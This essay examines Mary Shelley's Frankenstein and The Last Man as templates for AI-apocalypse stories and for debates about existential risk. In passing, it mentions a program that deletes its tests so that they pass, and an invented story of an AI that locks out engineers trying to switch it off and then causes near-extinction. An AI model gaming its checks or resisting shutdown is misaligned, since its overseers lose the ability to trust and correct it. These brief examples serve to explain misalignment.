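# Frankenstein and The Last Man as templates for AI apocalypse stories, and their influence on thinking about existential risk

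## The two novels and what it means for a story to be a template

The English novelist Mary Shelley (1797–1851) wrote *Frankenstein* (1818), about a student who makes a living being and loses control of it, and *The Last Man* (1826), about a plague that kills everyone but one man, so far as he can discover. Many later stories about artificial intelligence (AI) combine the two plots. People build a machine, it escapes their control, and humanity dies out or nearly does. People who think AI might cause such a catastrophe invoke Frankenstein, and so do people who think the worry is foolish. It is harder to tell whether the novels and the later stories have changed what anyone believes or does about AI.

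An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The second would include a future in which humanity survived under rulers it could never remove. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any person at almost every kind of intellectual work. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment can be trivial, as when a program told to make software pass its tests deletes the tests. Writers on AI risk mostly fear misalignment in a superintelligence, because the people who noticed the error might no longer be able to correct it.

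### Frankenstein

Victor Frankenstein, a young man from Geneva, studies at the University of Ingolstadt, discovers how to give life to dead matter, and spends nearly two years building a large human form. When it opens its eyes, he finds it hideous and runs out of the room. The creature, who never gets a name, wanders off and learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family. Almost everyone he approaches reacts with terror or violence. He kills Victor's young brother William and frames a servant, Justine, who is executed for the murder. He then asks Victor for a female companion. Victor agrees and starts work in Orkney, but he fears what a second creature might lead to and tears the unfinished body apart. In revenge, the creature murders Victor's closest friend, and later Victor's bride on their wedding night. Victor chases him to the Arctic and dies aboard the ship of an explorer,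 Robert Walton. The creature comes aboard, mourns over the body, tells Walton that he will burn himself to death, and drifts away on the ice. Shelley does not show whether he does it.

Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein* in June 1816, when she was eighteen and still Mary Godwin. She had travelled to Geneva with the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley, whom she married that December, and they had joined the poet Lord Byron and his doctor, John Polidori. In her introduction to the 1831 edition, she recalled "a wet, ungenial summer" in which rain often confined them to the house for days. They read German ghost stories in French translation, and Byron proposed that each of them write one. Every morning she had to admit that she had no idea for hers. Then one night she listened to Byron and Percy Shelley discuss whether anyone would ever discover the principle of life, went to bed, and could not sleep. She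 pictured a student kneeling beside the thing he had put together, saw it stir, and saw him rush away, hoping it would die by itself.

Mary Shelley wrote that account fifteen years after the event, and some of it may be wrong. Polidori recorded a conversation "about principles" in mid-June, but it was between himself and Percy Shelley. According to the Shelley-Godwin Archive's *Frankenstein Chronology*, this may be the talk that Mary Shelley later remembered as Byron's.

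The bad weather was caused by Mount Tambora, a volcano in the Dutch East Indies that erupted in April 1815 and whose dust cloud eventually spread around the globe. Harvests failed. In Switzerland, hunger led to violence and a state of emergency, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Shelley, Mary Wollstonecraft*. Scientists did not quantify the eruption's effect on the European summer of 1816 until much later, though people had long assumed the link. *New study investigates the important role of Tambora eruption* (Davies, 2019) reported that the cold would have been almost impossible without the eruption, while the wet conditions would have been less likely. The rain kept the party indoors, so the popular idea that a volcano led to *Frankenstein* goes a little further than the evidence.

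Mary Shelley finished *Frankenstein* in April or May 1817 and published it anonymously on 1 January 1818, in 500 copies. *Introduction to The Frankenstein Notebooks* (Robinson, 1996), the standard study of her manuscripts, gives these dates. She later recalled that Percy Shelley wrote the preface, which is in her voice. In it, he mentioned that the physician Erasmus Darwin and some German physiologists thought the event behind the story not impossible, but denied giving the idea "the remotest degree of serious faith". The novel's purpose was to offer a new view of human passions, and neither of the Shelleys presented it as a forecast.

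A second edition followed in 1823 and a revised one on 31 October 1831. Shelley wrote in 1831 that she had "changed no portion of the story", but this understated her revisions. Robinson notes that Elizabeth, whom Victor marries, is now a foundling instead of his cousin, and that a new chapter makes room for much more about his childhood. He adds that many teachers and students treat the two texts as different novels. The Marymount University annotators of the 1818 text, *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, point to a change that matters more for a story about responsibility, because it can alter the moral a reader draws about makers. As they read it, Victor's own pride is to blame in 1818, whereas in 1831 he is at the mercy of fate or chance.

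### The Last Man

Shelley opens *The Last Man* in 1818 in a cave near Naples, where the narrator finds leaves bearing the writings of the Sibyl, an ancient prophetess, and pieces them together into the life story of Lionel Verney, an Englishman of the late twenty-first century. The king of England abdicates in 2073 and the country becomes a republic. Verney, an orphan who grew up half wild, befriends Adrian, the king's philanthropic son, and Lord Raymond, an ambitious nobleman who becomes Lord Protector and then leaves to fight for the Greeks against the Turks. Raymond dies in an explosion in Constantinople, which plague has already nearly emptied. The disease spreads west and returns each summer. It kills only human beings, while plants and animals thrive. When few people remain in England, Adrian leads them abroad, and only four are alive by the time they reach Switzerland. A child dies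 of typhus, Adrian drowns in a storm along with Raymond's daughter, and Verney swims ashore alone.

Lionel Verney goes to Rome, partly because any other survivor might do the same, but nobody comes. He rides, reads, talks to the statues, and spends a year writing his history for readers who will probably never exist. At the end of *The Last Man* (Romantic Circles' online text), he climbs St Peter's, carves "2100, last year of the world" on its topmost stone, and prepares to sail the Mediterranean coasts with a dog and a few books to look for someone else.

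Henry Colburn published *The Last Man* in London on 23 January 1826, and reviewers savaged it. Percy Shelley had died on 8 July 1822 and Byron in 1824. In her journal for 14 May 1824, Mary Shelley described herself as "the last relic of a beloved race". The literary scholar Elisabetta Marino quotes the entry in *Mary Shelley's The Last Man* (The Keats-Shelley Blog, 2026). Like many earlier readers, she takes Adrian for Percy Shelley, Raymond for Byron, and Verney for Mary Shelley herself, so the plot owes much to private grief. Marino also thinks that Shelley meant the novel as a warning. The frame is set in 1818 and the catastrophe exists only as a prophecy assembled from scattered leaves, so readers who recognise their own mistakes in it still have time to behave differently.

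### Roles and steps

A template is a plot with fixed roles and steps that a later writer can fill with new characters and technology. The five most important parts of the template for the stories discussed here are a maker, a made being, a moment when the maker loses control, the reach of the harm, and the people who survive.

In one invented example, a company builds a program to run a country's power stations. One night the engineers try to switch it off and find that it has locked them out. It then takes over every other country's power supply and lets the cities freeze and starve, and one technician survives to describe it.

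| Slot | *Frankenstein* | *The Last Man* | The power-station story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Victor | None | The company |
| Made being | The creature | None; a plague does the killing | The program |
| Loss of control | Victor abandons the creature, then cannot command him | Nobody had control to lose | The engineers cannot switch the program off |
| Reach of the harm | Victor, his family and friends | The human species | Almost everyone |
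| Survivors | Walton, one of Victor's brothers, perhaps the creature | Verney, as far as he knows | One technician |

*Frankenstein* is a lost-control plot, in which someone makes a capable being, loses control of it, and suffers for it. *The Last Man* is an extinction plot, in which humanity dies out and usually a last survivor tells the tale. The power-station story combines the two plots, with created beings that cause human extinction or come close to it. Its maker and disobedient creation come from the lost-control plot, and the scale of its ending and its lonely witness come from the extinction plot.

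Filling the slots takes some judgement, and the third is the least obvious. In the fifth chapter of *Frankenstein*, the creature comes to Victor's bedside and stretches out a hand, and Victor runs away. When he finds his rooms empty the next day, he claps his hands for joy. He has abandoned what he made without being overpowered. The creature announces a reversal of power only much later, in chapter 20 of the 1831 text: "You are my creator, but I am your master". A modern writer can turn the first scene into a story about engineers who release a system and stop paying attention to it, or the second into a story about a system that refuses an order. The writer also has to decide why the creature turns violent, which critics disagree about.

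Shelley herself reused older material. Her subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, refers to the Titan of Greek myth who in some versions made mankind and in others stole fire for it. She wrote in the *Author's Introduction* that invention "does not consist in creating out of void, but out of chaos". The novelist Brian Aldiss argued in 1973 that *Frankenstein* was the first science fiction novel. An entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* rejects this as a claim about subject matter, since Margaret Cavendish and others wrote about invented worlds long before, but credits Aldiss with seeing how new the book felt. The dispute matters little here, because a plot can be a template without being the first of its kind, so long as later writers find it easy to reuse.

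### Four meanings of influence

When people say that *Frankenstein* influenced the debate about AI, they may mean that a modern fear resembles the novel, that someone borrowed words or images from it, that it changed what someone believed, or that it changed what someone did. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the next.

Resemblances between two stories are easy to find, but they can mislead about whether one influenced the other. In 1790, 28 years before Shelley's novel appeared, the French writer François-Félix Nogaret published a parable of the Revolution in which an inventor called Frankésteïn builds an automaton. Nogaret even compares his inventor to Prometheus. Lechtanski, in *Nanovic fellow reveals existence of French Frankenstein*, described an article by the literary scholar Julia Douthwaite that drew attention to the tale. Nobody has shown that Shelley read it,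 and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Nogaret, François-Félix* treats any connection as superficial. Frankésteïn ends up married to the heroine's sister, and his automaton is a machine that plays music, whereas Shelley's creature is conscious and made of human parts.

The same caution applies to machines. A resemblance between a novel and a later fear does not show that one caused the other. Both may descend from an older story, or two people may have noticed the same possibility separately. An engineer who had never heard of Frankenstein could still work out that a capable machine might not do what its owner wants.

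To show borrowing, one needs a trace, such as a quotation, a name or a distinctive image, and some reason to think the borrower could have encountered the original. Shelley clearly borrowed from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. The 1818 title page of *Frankenstein* quotes the lines in which Adam asks whether he ever requested his maker to make him, and the creature later reads the poem. A politician who calls an AI system "a Frankenstein" has likewise borrowed from Shelley, even if only through a film or a joke. But the word alone does not show whether the story influenced the politician's opinion. The politician may have held that opinion for years and used the name because everybody knows it.

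Showing that a story changed people's beliefs requires comparing what they think after encountering it with what they thought before, or with what similar people who never encountered it think. The cleanest comparison comes from an experiment that assigns people to a story at random. A researcher's statement that a certain novel started them thinking also deserves some weight, but people are unreliable judges of where their opinions came from. Memory can also fail over time, and Shelley may have confused Byron with Polidori after fifteen years.

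A change in action is even harder to show. It requires a record of what someone did, such as a vote, a grant or a design decision, and reason to think they would have acted differently without the story. *Disentangling the causes of the 1816 European year without a summer* did the equivalent for the weather of 1816. It used summers with similar patterns of air pressure, some from historical observations and some from climate simulations without the eruption, to separate the volcano's contribution from random variation. Historians have no comparable simulations of a world without *Frankenstein*. They usually rely on drafts, minutes and participants' recollections, which seldom settle what would otherwise have happened.

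The amount of this evidence depends on whether the stories are supposed to have influenced writers on AI risk, the public, governments, or AI systems themselves. Writers leave books and interviews, so their borrowings are fairly easy to check, but there is usually no record of what they believed before they read a given novel. Members of the public can answer surveys and take part in experiments. Governments keep good records of what legislators said and enacted, but much poorer records of why. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which include novels and film scripts about dangerous machines as well as arguments about AI risk. It is awkward to speak of a model changing its beliefs, but researchers can run an experiment on it that they cannot run on a parliament, by training one copy on the stories and another without them and comparing how the two behave.

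## Frankenstein and the plot of a maker who loses control

In *Frankenstein*, Victor makes a living being, and most of the people he loves die because of it. Readers disagree about what went wrong, and the advice about AI they draw from the novel depends on whether they think Victor should never have started or should have stayed with the creature once it came to life. Shelley gives him many chances to act differently, and it helps to go through them in order before taking sides.

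### What Victor could still have done

In the 1818 text, reproduced by Project Gutenberg, Victor works alone in a room at the top of the house and stops writing home for so long that his father asks what he is doing. He tells neither his friends nor the professors who admire his chemistry about the work. He considers beginning with something simpler than a human being, but his first success has excited him too much. He also makes the creature about eight feet tall, against his original plan, because small parts were slowing him down. Its size later helps make it terrifying to meet and very hard to catch. Before the creature is alive, Victor could still stop without hurting anyone, show the discovery to M. Waldman, the chemist who encouraged him, or build something less powerful.

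The creature comes to life at one in the morning, and Victor flees. He then falls ill for several months while his friend Henry Clerval nurses him. He could have gone back upstairs, asked Clerval for help, or searched the countryside, but he never tells Clerval what he has done and never looks for the creature. Once he recovers, he reads Persian and Arabic authors with Clerval and goes on a walking tour. The creature spends his first days in the forest near Ingolstadt, cold, weeping and unable to tell his senses apart, and that is when he would have been easiest to guide.

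The creature has to bring himself up. He enjoys the warmth of a fire left by beggars, and learns that it burns when he puts his hand in it. Villagers drive him off with stones, and he hides in a hovel built against a cottage, where he watches a poor family, the De Laceys, through a crack in the wall. He steals their food at night until he notices they are going hungry. After that he lives on berries and nuts and secretly gathers their firewood. He learns to speak and then to read, and finds a few books. When he finally approaches the blind father, the son, Felix, comes home and tears him away from the old man. The family leaves for good, and the creature burns down the empty cottage. Later he pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and her companion shoots him.

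Victor takes no part in any of this. He might have changed the outcome by vouching for the creature, since nobody else could have told the De Laceys who their visitor was. The creature partly blames his own tactics, and thinks he should have befriended the father over a longer period before showing himself to the children.

The creature first kills near Geneva. He meets William, Victor's young brother, and seizes him, hoping that so small a child will have no prejudice and can grow up as his companion. When William screams and mentions that his father is M. Frankenstein, the creature strangles him, rejoices, and hides the boy's locket in the dress of Justine, the family's servant. Victor, on his way home, sees the creature in a flash of lightning and is certain at once that he has found the murderer. He tells his family that he knows who did it and that Justine is innocent, but he does not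 explain. He fears that people will blame the story on his earlier fever, and he doubts that anyone could arrest a being who can climb a nearly vertical mountain. The judges might well have laughed at him, but he never tells them what he knows, and Justine is hanged.

On a glacier in the Alps, the creature tells Victor his story and demands a female companion. Victor refuses, then gives in. He could have offered his own friendship instead. That might have been enough, because the creature says he would make peace with all humanity for the sake of one being who felt kindly towards him. But Victor decides that he cannot sympathise with the creature, and does not consider the idea further.

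In Orkney, Victor destroys the half-made companion because he fears what the pair might lead to. The creature kills Clerval and warns Victor that he will be with him on his wedding night. Victor assumes the threat is against himself. He has promised to tell Elizabeth his secret the day after they marry, and on the wedding night he sends her to bed and patrols the house with a pistol. If he had warned her beforehand, she could at least have decided whether to marry him. He tells a magistrate everything only after her death. The magistrate half believes him and replies that a pursuit would probably fail.

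Victor pursues the creature anyway, across Russia and on to the Arctic ice. The creature now chooses the route, leaving messages and even food so that Victor will keep following. Victor could still give up, but he asks Walton, the explorer who rescues him, to kill the creature for him. His options have steadily worsened. At the start he could have prevented everything by stopping work, and each time he kept silent afterward, he had more to confess.

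### Four explanations

Most of the evidence about the creature's character comes from the creature himself, when he wants something. Walton is wary of him for that reason and remembers Victor's warning about his eloquence. But Walton reports that Victor read and corrected his notes, especially the conversations with the creature. Victor had no motive to make his enemy more likeable, so the sympathetic passages are somewhat more credible. Walton has also seen letters between Felix and Safie, the woman Felix loves. These support the creature's claim that he lived beside the cottage, though they can't show how he felt there.

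One explanation is that Victor should not have made the creature at all. Victor often says this himself, but not consistently. He tells Walton to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", and he remembers robbing graves and torturing live animals for his work. But when Walton's sailors, trapped in the ice, ask to go home, Victor calls them cowards and urges them to press on. In his last speech he tells Walton to avoid ambition, then wonders why he is saying so, since another man may succeed where he failed. He also says he has examined his past conduct and does not find it blameable. Walton, another ambitious man, does turn back, though mainly because his crew insists.

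Applied to AI, this explanation implies that developers shouldn't build it. Victor could have prevented the creature's existence by himself, because only he knew how to give life to dead matter. He refuses to tell Walton the method, and it dies with him. If one AI company stopped, however, its competitors would still have most of the same knowledge, so many makers would have to agree to stop to achieve the same effect.

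A reader may instead think that Victor's crime was deserting the creature, not making him. The creature calls Victor "Unfeeling, heartless creator" and asks why a maker should be free to make a being and then drive it away. Victor partly agrees. On the glacier he feels for the first time that a creator has duties, and that he ought to make the creature happy before complaining of his wickedness. On his deathbed he says again that he was bound to look after the creature, but adds that his duties to other human beings were greater. The timing also complicates this reading, because the creature lives alone for many months after Victor runs away and, apart from stealing food, harms nobody. He declares war on humanity only after Felix attacks him. Desertion left him without a protector, but it was other people who provoked him. For AI, this reading suggests that developers should take care of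 what they build, which would mean watching a system after its release, keeping someone responsible for it, and being ready to correct or withdraw it.

The creature himself blames many more people. In his final speech he asks why he should count as the only criminal "when all human kind sinned against me", and he names Felix and the man who shot him, the companion of a girl he had rescued. Both men, the villagers and the rest of the De Laceys attack or flee from him before he has hurt anyone, though in Felix's defence, he came home to find a stranger eight feet tall clinging to his blind father. Yet cruelty did not ruin Justine, whose mother treated her very badly. Elizabeth writes in a letter that Justine still grew up grateful and gentle. The comparison is imperfect, because Victor's mother took Justine in when she was twelve, and nobody ever took in the creature. It does suggest that one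 kind household can make up for a good deal of cruelty. For AI, the lesson would be to treat it well. That is sensible if an AI system can suffer, or if bad treatment makes it more dangerous, and these are separate questions.

The last possibility, which Victor believes, is that the creature was defective from the start. When he sees the creature in the storm, he concludes that he has released "a depraved wretch, whose delight was in carnage and misery". Some of the creature's behaviour supports him. Rejection might explain a killing in anger, but framing Justine takes thought, and she had never met the creature. Near the end, the creature describes himself as the slave of an impulse that he hated and could not disobey. But Victor reaches his verdict before they have exchanged a word, and he treats having had the idea as proof of it. A defect from the start also fits badly with the months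 the creature spent gathering firewood. Victor demonstrably got the creature's appearance wrong, and the only person who receives the creature kindly is blind.

This explanation implies that AI developers should engineer their systems better. Victor was a careless engineer, even on a more generous view of the creature's mind. He made the creature large to save time, tested nothing on a smaller scale, and had no way to stop the creature once it woke.

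The explanations can all be partly true. If Victor had stopped his work or stayed with the creature, or if Felix had listened to it, William might have lived. People usually choose among the explanations because they want to know whom to blame or what to change next time, and the answers may differ. Felix behaved understandably, and it would be hard to prevent every such meeting, whereas Victor's flight was both blameworthy and easy to avoid.

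### How the stage and the screen moved the blame

The first stage adaptation of the novel, Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein*, opened in London in July 1823. Peake used the title to explain Frankenstein's downfall. Shelley saw the play that summer and was amused that the playbill listed the creature as a row of dashes. In the novel, the creature meets Frankenstein on a glacier and accuses him of neglect. Peake's creature can't make that accusation because he doesn't speak, though he responds to music and can still seem pitiable. Without the accusation, Frankenstein's obvious fault became his presumption in making the creature. An avalanche kills both of them at the end.

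Shelley's 1831 revision of *Frankenstein* puts more stress on fate and makes Victor less free. Looking back on his youth, he concludes that "Destiny was too potent" for any good influence to save him. If so, he could hardly have done otherwise, and the list of missed chances counts for somewhat less. In her introduction to the same edition, Shelley also called it "supremely frightful" for a human being to imitate the work of the Creator. That comes close to Peake's explanation, though the revised novel keeps the creature's long speech and his complaint.

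James Whale's 1931 film introduced the defective brain that many people now remember. Fritz, the assistant, goes to a medical school to steal a brain, drops the healthy one, and takes a jar marked as abnormal. Henry Frankenstein, as the film names him, unknowingly puts this brain in the creature. When his old teacher tells him that it came from a criminal, he replies that it is only a piece of dead tissue. A viewer could conclude that the experiment would have worked with the healthy brain, which would make the story about a faulty part rather than the maker's responsibility. The film also suggests other causes. Before the story starts, an actor warns the audience that Frankenstein tried to make a man without reckoning upon God, and Fritz later torments the creature with a burning torch. The creature again cannot speak, so he cannot weigh these causes against each other.

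By then the popular meaning had drifted far from Shelley's text. The *Frankenstein Monster* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction defines the phrase as a monster that turns on and destroys its irresponsible creator, but notes that Shelley's creature begins as a gentle soul. Someone who says "Frankenstein" about AI may be thinking of Shelley's, Peake's or Whale's version, or none of them.

### The creature as an abandoned child

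Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, has worked out in unusual detail what makers might owe to the things they make. *Artificial Life After Frankenstein* (Botting, 2021), which she published as Eileen Hunt Botting, addresses three fears that she finds in current political thought about AI and genetic engineering: that artificial life will end the world, that it will destroy nature, and that it will extinguish love. She regards all three as myths and argues against them using both of Shelley's apocalyptic novels and later science fiction.

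Hunt treats the end of the world mainly as the singularity, an imagined point at which technological progress speeds up beyond human control. Ed Finn, director of the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, describes her reply in *How We Practice Hope* (Finn, 2021). Hunt argues that people are already a kind of artificial intelligence, because culture, tools and myths have formed them, and that what they have learned from their past will shape the AI they conceive. She also thinks Shelley left the endings of both novels open, so that better days remain possible. In her view, modern writers should follow Shelley's example and tell stories that help solve problems instead of reproducing fear.

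Hunt's answer on nature starts from the same claim, that people are artificial to begin with. If they are, the arrival of artificial life is a less radical break than it seems, and one can ask what its makers owe it. Hunt proposes political rights for genetically modified children and then extends them to a wider "Bureau of Rights and Duties of Artificial Creatures". The bureau is a chest of drawers, with general social and ethical relations in the top drawer and more ambitious items, such as a duty not to discriminate against artificial life, in the lower ones. It also contains a right not to suffer abuse and a duty to care for others in need. Every right for a creature therefore comes with an obligation for somebody else, often its maker.

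On love, Hunt disagrees with philosophers such as Michael Sandel, Jürgen Habermas and Francis Fukuyama, who worry that remaking human life would damage what people value in one another. She replies that nobody has full access to another mind, and that loving a child, a partner or an artificial creature means accepting that gap and caring for them anyway.

Hunt reads *Frankenstein* as the story of a child whose father deserts him. In a WBUR interview around Halloween 2025, *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, she connected this reading with Shelley's own life. Shelley's first baby, born two months early, died in March 1815, and Shelley dreamed of warming her back to life. Victor begins his work after his mother's death and makes a being who has no mother. Hunt said feminist scholars have called this deprivation tyrannical. On this reading, the creature's speech on the glacier is the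 complaint of a neglected son, and his crimes do not cancel Victor's duty to him.

Finn admires the practical detail of the rights and duties but has reservations about the rest. He suspects that the discussion of the singularity is partly an excuse to enjoy imagining an apocalypse from a safe distance, when climate change and nuclear war are more immediate threats. He also finds the chapter on love rather cold.

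Hunt gives a good argument that a maker has obligations to a being that can be harmed, but the argument has a more serious limit, which is that it does not show that a maker who meets those obligations will be safe from the being. Calling the end of the world a myth also does not settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. Her comparison somewhat exaggerates the creature's intelligence too, since she called him a superintelligence on WBUR. He is stronger and hardier than any man and learns quickly, but Shelley gives him roughly the mind of a brilliant person, one Victor could have argued with as an equal.

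### Loving the monster

The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour drew a similar lesson for technology in general. In his essay "Love Your Monsters", which The New Atlantis dates to 2012, he wrote that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature, not inventing it through hubris and high technology. He concluded that people should look after their technologies as they do their children. In the passage that Autonomies reprinted, he cites the creature's claim that he was good until misery made him a fiend. Latour was writing mainly for environmentalists. According to The Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, he wanted them to rethink their attitude to inventions such as genetically modified crops, which opponents had nicknamed Frankenfoods.

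Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, had anticipated much of this in 1977. In "Frankenstein's Problem", the last chapter of his book *Autonomous Technology*, he described Victor as a man who brings something new into the world and then tries hard to forget it. Winner thought that modern societies do the same with large technical systems, which they build, come to depend on, and then treat as if nobody had chosen the consequences. His remedies were more political than Latour's. He wanted the people who would live with a technology to have a say in its design, and he wanted designs that non-experts could understand and owners could still change. He also proposed that people sometimes unplug or dismantle a system to learn how much they had come to need it. One could try this with an AI service, although the experiment would become more disruptive with every year of dependence.

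Clive Hamilton, an Australian writer on ethics, objected that Latour had the wrong maker in mind. In *Love Your Scapegoats* (Hamilton), he rewrites the plot so that Victor is only a nervous assistant. The real creator is Professor Waldman, who stays in the laboratory when the creature wakes and glories in it. Some makers, like Waldman, are too fond of what they have made to run away. A company that is proud of its AI system, attends to it constantly and earns money from it has not abandoned it, but may still be the last to admit that the system is dangerous.

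Good care does not guarantee good behaviour even in a child, and a deeper problem with the comparison to children is that an AI system may lack the traits that make care work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued this in a 2008 essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*. Loving parents often raise kind children because evolution has equipped children to respond to love that way. A programmer who copied the loving parents without the child's built-in response would be like someone who pulls a lever off a wall and expects it to work without the machinery behind it.

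Shelley gave her creature human responses that nobody had to teach him. He weeps at music he has never heard before and feels sorry for hungry strangers. If he is telling the truth, kind treatment could have built on these responses. The developers of an AI system cannot assume that it has them. Today's language models learn from human writing and may have picked up some of these responses, so the analogy between the creature and AI could be less hopeless than it looked in 2008, but researchers would have to test that rather than infer it from a novel. A child also spends years too weak to do much damage while its parents correct their mistakes, but Victor had only a few weeks before his creature could outrun him.

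The objection weakens some versions of care more than others. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* summarises Latour's idea as constant tending, fretting and adjustment, without any hope of complete control, and gives OpenAI as an example. A developer can watch a system closely and prepare to shut it down without believing that affection will make it kind. The stronger promise, that a well-treated creation will be good, depends on what sort of mind it has. The creature makes this promise to Victor on the glacier, but Victor destroys the creature's companion before the promise can be tested.

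### Which explanation people choose now

Newspapers and magazines have often returned to *Frankenstein* in 2025 and 2026, partly because of Guillermo del Toro's film, which reached Netflix in November 2025. Del Toro blames the maker. In remarks that WBUR replayed, he said he wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the "tech bros", who create things without considering the consequences. He also said that natural stupidity worried him more than artificial intelligence. His Victor has an abusive father and passes the abuse on to the creature. Del Toro also invented a war profiteer who pays for the work because he hopes to live forever. He remarked that no generation in history has been raised right, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by raising it like a child.

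The film's marketers told different stories about it. Strange and Wondrous, a newsletter by a historian of science, reproduces a poster with the slogan "Only monsters play god", which condemns the act of creation itself. The historian is more interested in the people around Victor, and compares the lone genius to the lone mass shooter because the popular story leaves out the enablers of both. For AI, those enablers would include investors and customers as well as engineers.

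In *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster* (2026), the Chicago columnist Nick Patricca wrote that Victor's great failure was to walk away from the creature and leave it to learn about the world alone, and that "We are Victor now". The headline uses the name in its popular sense, for a monster that needs restraining, but the column opens with this reading, which is much closer to Shelley's novel. Eleven days later, in *AI's Frankenstein Moment* (2026), Joseph Luzzi argued in TIME that the novel can help people understand AI and address its problems.

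Others are closer to Peake. The Culturist (2026), in *What Is Special About Human Beings?*, finds a warning against technological hubris in the novel and asks whether anyone could ever manufacture what makes human life valuable. *Bring AI under human control*, an editorial in the Catholic weekly The Tablet, compares the fear of AI to Frankenstein and says politicians should take note of that fear even if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. In The Mining Journal's *Is Halloween a time for Frankenstein?* (2026), a columnist starts from his love of the film and wonders whether AI could be this century's version of the story. He misdates the book to 1810 instead of 1818.

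In *Have we lost control over AI?* (Garzón, 2026), Alberto Garzón, a former Spanish government minister, calls the monster a convenient story that distracts people from the doctor. He finds it odd that the executives who warn that AI could wipe out humanity are those who stand to gain most from building it, and that their companies' share prices have meanwhile soared. He would rather discuss lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few firms, and the electricity and water that data centres use. But his complaint is about the popular image of the monster. Shelley kept the doctor in view throughout her novel, so a reader could use it to make Garzón's point.

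This selection is too small to show what most people think, but its writers take opposite advice from the same plot. This suggests that many of them already had an opinion about AI and found a reading of *Frankenstein* to match. None of these writers blames a faulty brain, although that explanation is closest to the daily work of engineers who try to correct misalignment.

The most detailed recent use of the story is Frankenstein, PBC, a parody website that offers the public shares in Victor's business. The business is an imaginary public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh the public good alongside profit. Much of the website's vocabulary parodies Anthropic, the public benefit corporation that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, becomes the Responsible Stitching Policy, under which Victor's company promises never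 to animate a being without suitable safeguards. The company adopted the policy after animating the creature, and the safeguards for a being of the creature's ability are still "under development".

The satirist includes every explanation in a version of the story where Frankenstein is a company founder. The founder puts the chance that his product will end the human race at one in ten, but goes ahead because he thinks someone less scrupulous would otherwise build it. He releases the creature some hours before the company is ready to support it, and the company starts a programme for the creature's welfare some time after he has run out of the room. The company's accounts of the public benefit so far list five deaths, one girl saved from drowning, and one household supplied with firewood. It has also written a constitution describing the benevolent character it hopes the creature will adopt,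 and is studying his reply that misery made him a fiend.

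## Victor Frankenstein's argument that a second creature could end humanity

Nearly all the harm in *Frankenstein* falls on one family and its friends, but at one point Victor argues that the whole human species is at stake. He is in Orkney, partway through building the companion he promised the creature, and he breaks his promise because of this argument.

Victor had touched on this danger earlier, when he met the creature on the glacier. In the 1831 text on Project Gutenberg, he at first refuses to make a companion because the pair's "joint wickedness might desolate the world". The creature offers to take his companion to South America, live on acorns and berries, and never see another human being. Victor objects that the creature longs for human sympathy and will come back for it with a helper. He gives in partly from pity and partly because he doubts that anyone could fight a being who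 lives in ice caves. He decides that justice to the creature and to other people requires him to agree, and he makes the creature swear to leave Europe for ever.

### The reasoning in Orkney

One evening Victor sits in his laboratory without enough light to work by and thinks about what he is doing. In chapter 20, Shelley gives him an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. He knows no more about the second creature's character than he knew about the first, who became a murderer. She might be far worse.
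2. The first creature has sworn to avoid people, but she has sworn nothing. She will probably be able to reason, and she may refuse to keep "a compact made before her creation".
3. The two might hate each other, or she might leave him for a man. He would then be alone again, and angrier.
4. If they get on, they will have children. Even from South America, their descendants might make "the very existence of the species of man" precarious.
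5. Victor has no right to expose all later generations to this for the sake of his own peace.

If the pair quarrel, the creature probably goes back to killing individuals, but if they are happy, they may found a species that threatens humanity. Victor dislikes the bargain either way, but his larger fear depends on the creature finding the companionship he asked for.

Victor is right that nobody can make a promise for someone who does not exist yet. He could have added that the pair's children would not have promised anything either, and that within a few generations most of the creatures would never have heard of Victor. But human children do not agree to their parents' promises either, and people do not usually treat that as a reason to stop having children. Victor needs another reason to expect the second creature to be dangerous. His only evidence is the first creature, who was harmless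 for months and turned violent after people attacked him. That suggests she would be dangerous mainly if she met people, which makes the plan to live in a wilderness look better than Victor allows.

### Could he have made a sterile companion?

Victor assumes that the pair could have children. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A female Frankenstein would lead to humanity's extinction, say scientists*, Marc Cadotte, an ecologist at the University of Toronto, called this "a pretty big assumption" about beings built from dead body parts. Still, the creature eats, weeps and recovers from a gunshot wound, so most of his organs evidently work, and Victor was reasonable to worry.

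More strangely, Victor never considers making the companion sterile. He chooses her parts himself and could presumably have left out the ovaries. The creature asks for a companion to exchange sympathy with and says nothing about wanting a family, so he might well have accepted a sterile one.

A sterile companion would have removed most, but not all, of the danger to the species. Victor had already made serious mistakes with the first creature, and he might have failed to make the second one sterile. The creature also had Victor's journal, which he had found in the clothes he took from Ingolstadt. It described every step of Victor's work in the four months before the creature came to life. If the pair had learned from the journal how to make a third creature, they could have increased their numbers without having children. The creature probably couldn't do this yet, because otherwise he would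 have had less reason to ask Victor for a companion.

Sterile beings can in theory wipe out fertile ones by using up the resources both need. Flores and Beltran modelled this as a way to control fruit flies in *Gause's exclusion principle revisited*. The result depended on how many sterile individuals were released at the start, and Frankenstein's two creatures would be far too few.

### Mellor's reading

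Victor's oversight makes more sense if the danger to humanity was not his only worry. The feminist literary critic Anne Mellor argued in *Mary Shelley* (1988) that his real fear is female sexuality. As she reads the passage, he is afraid that the companion will have a will of her own, choose her own partner, perhaps an ordinary man whom she could overpower, and be able to reproduce. Mellor compares his destruction of the companion's body to a rape.

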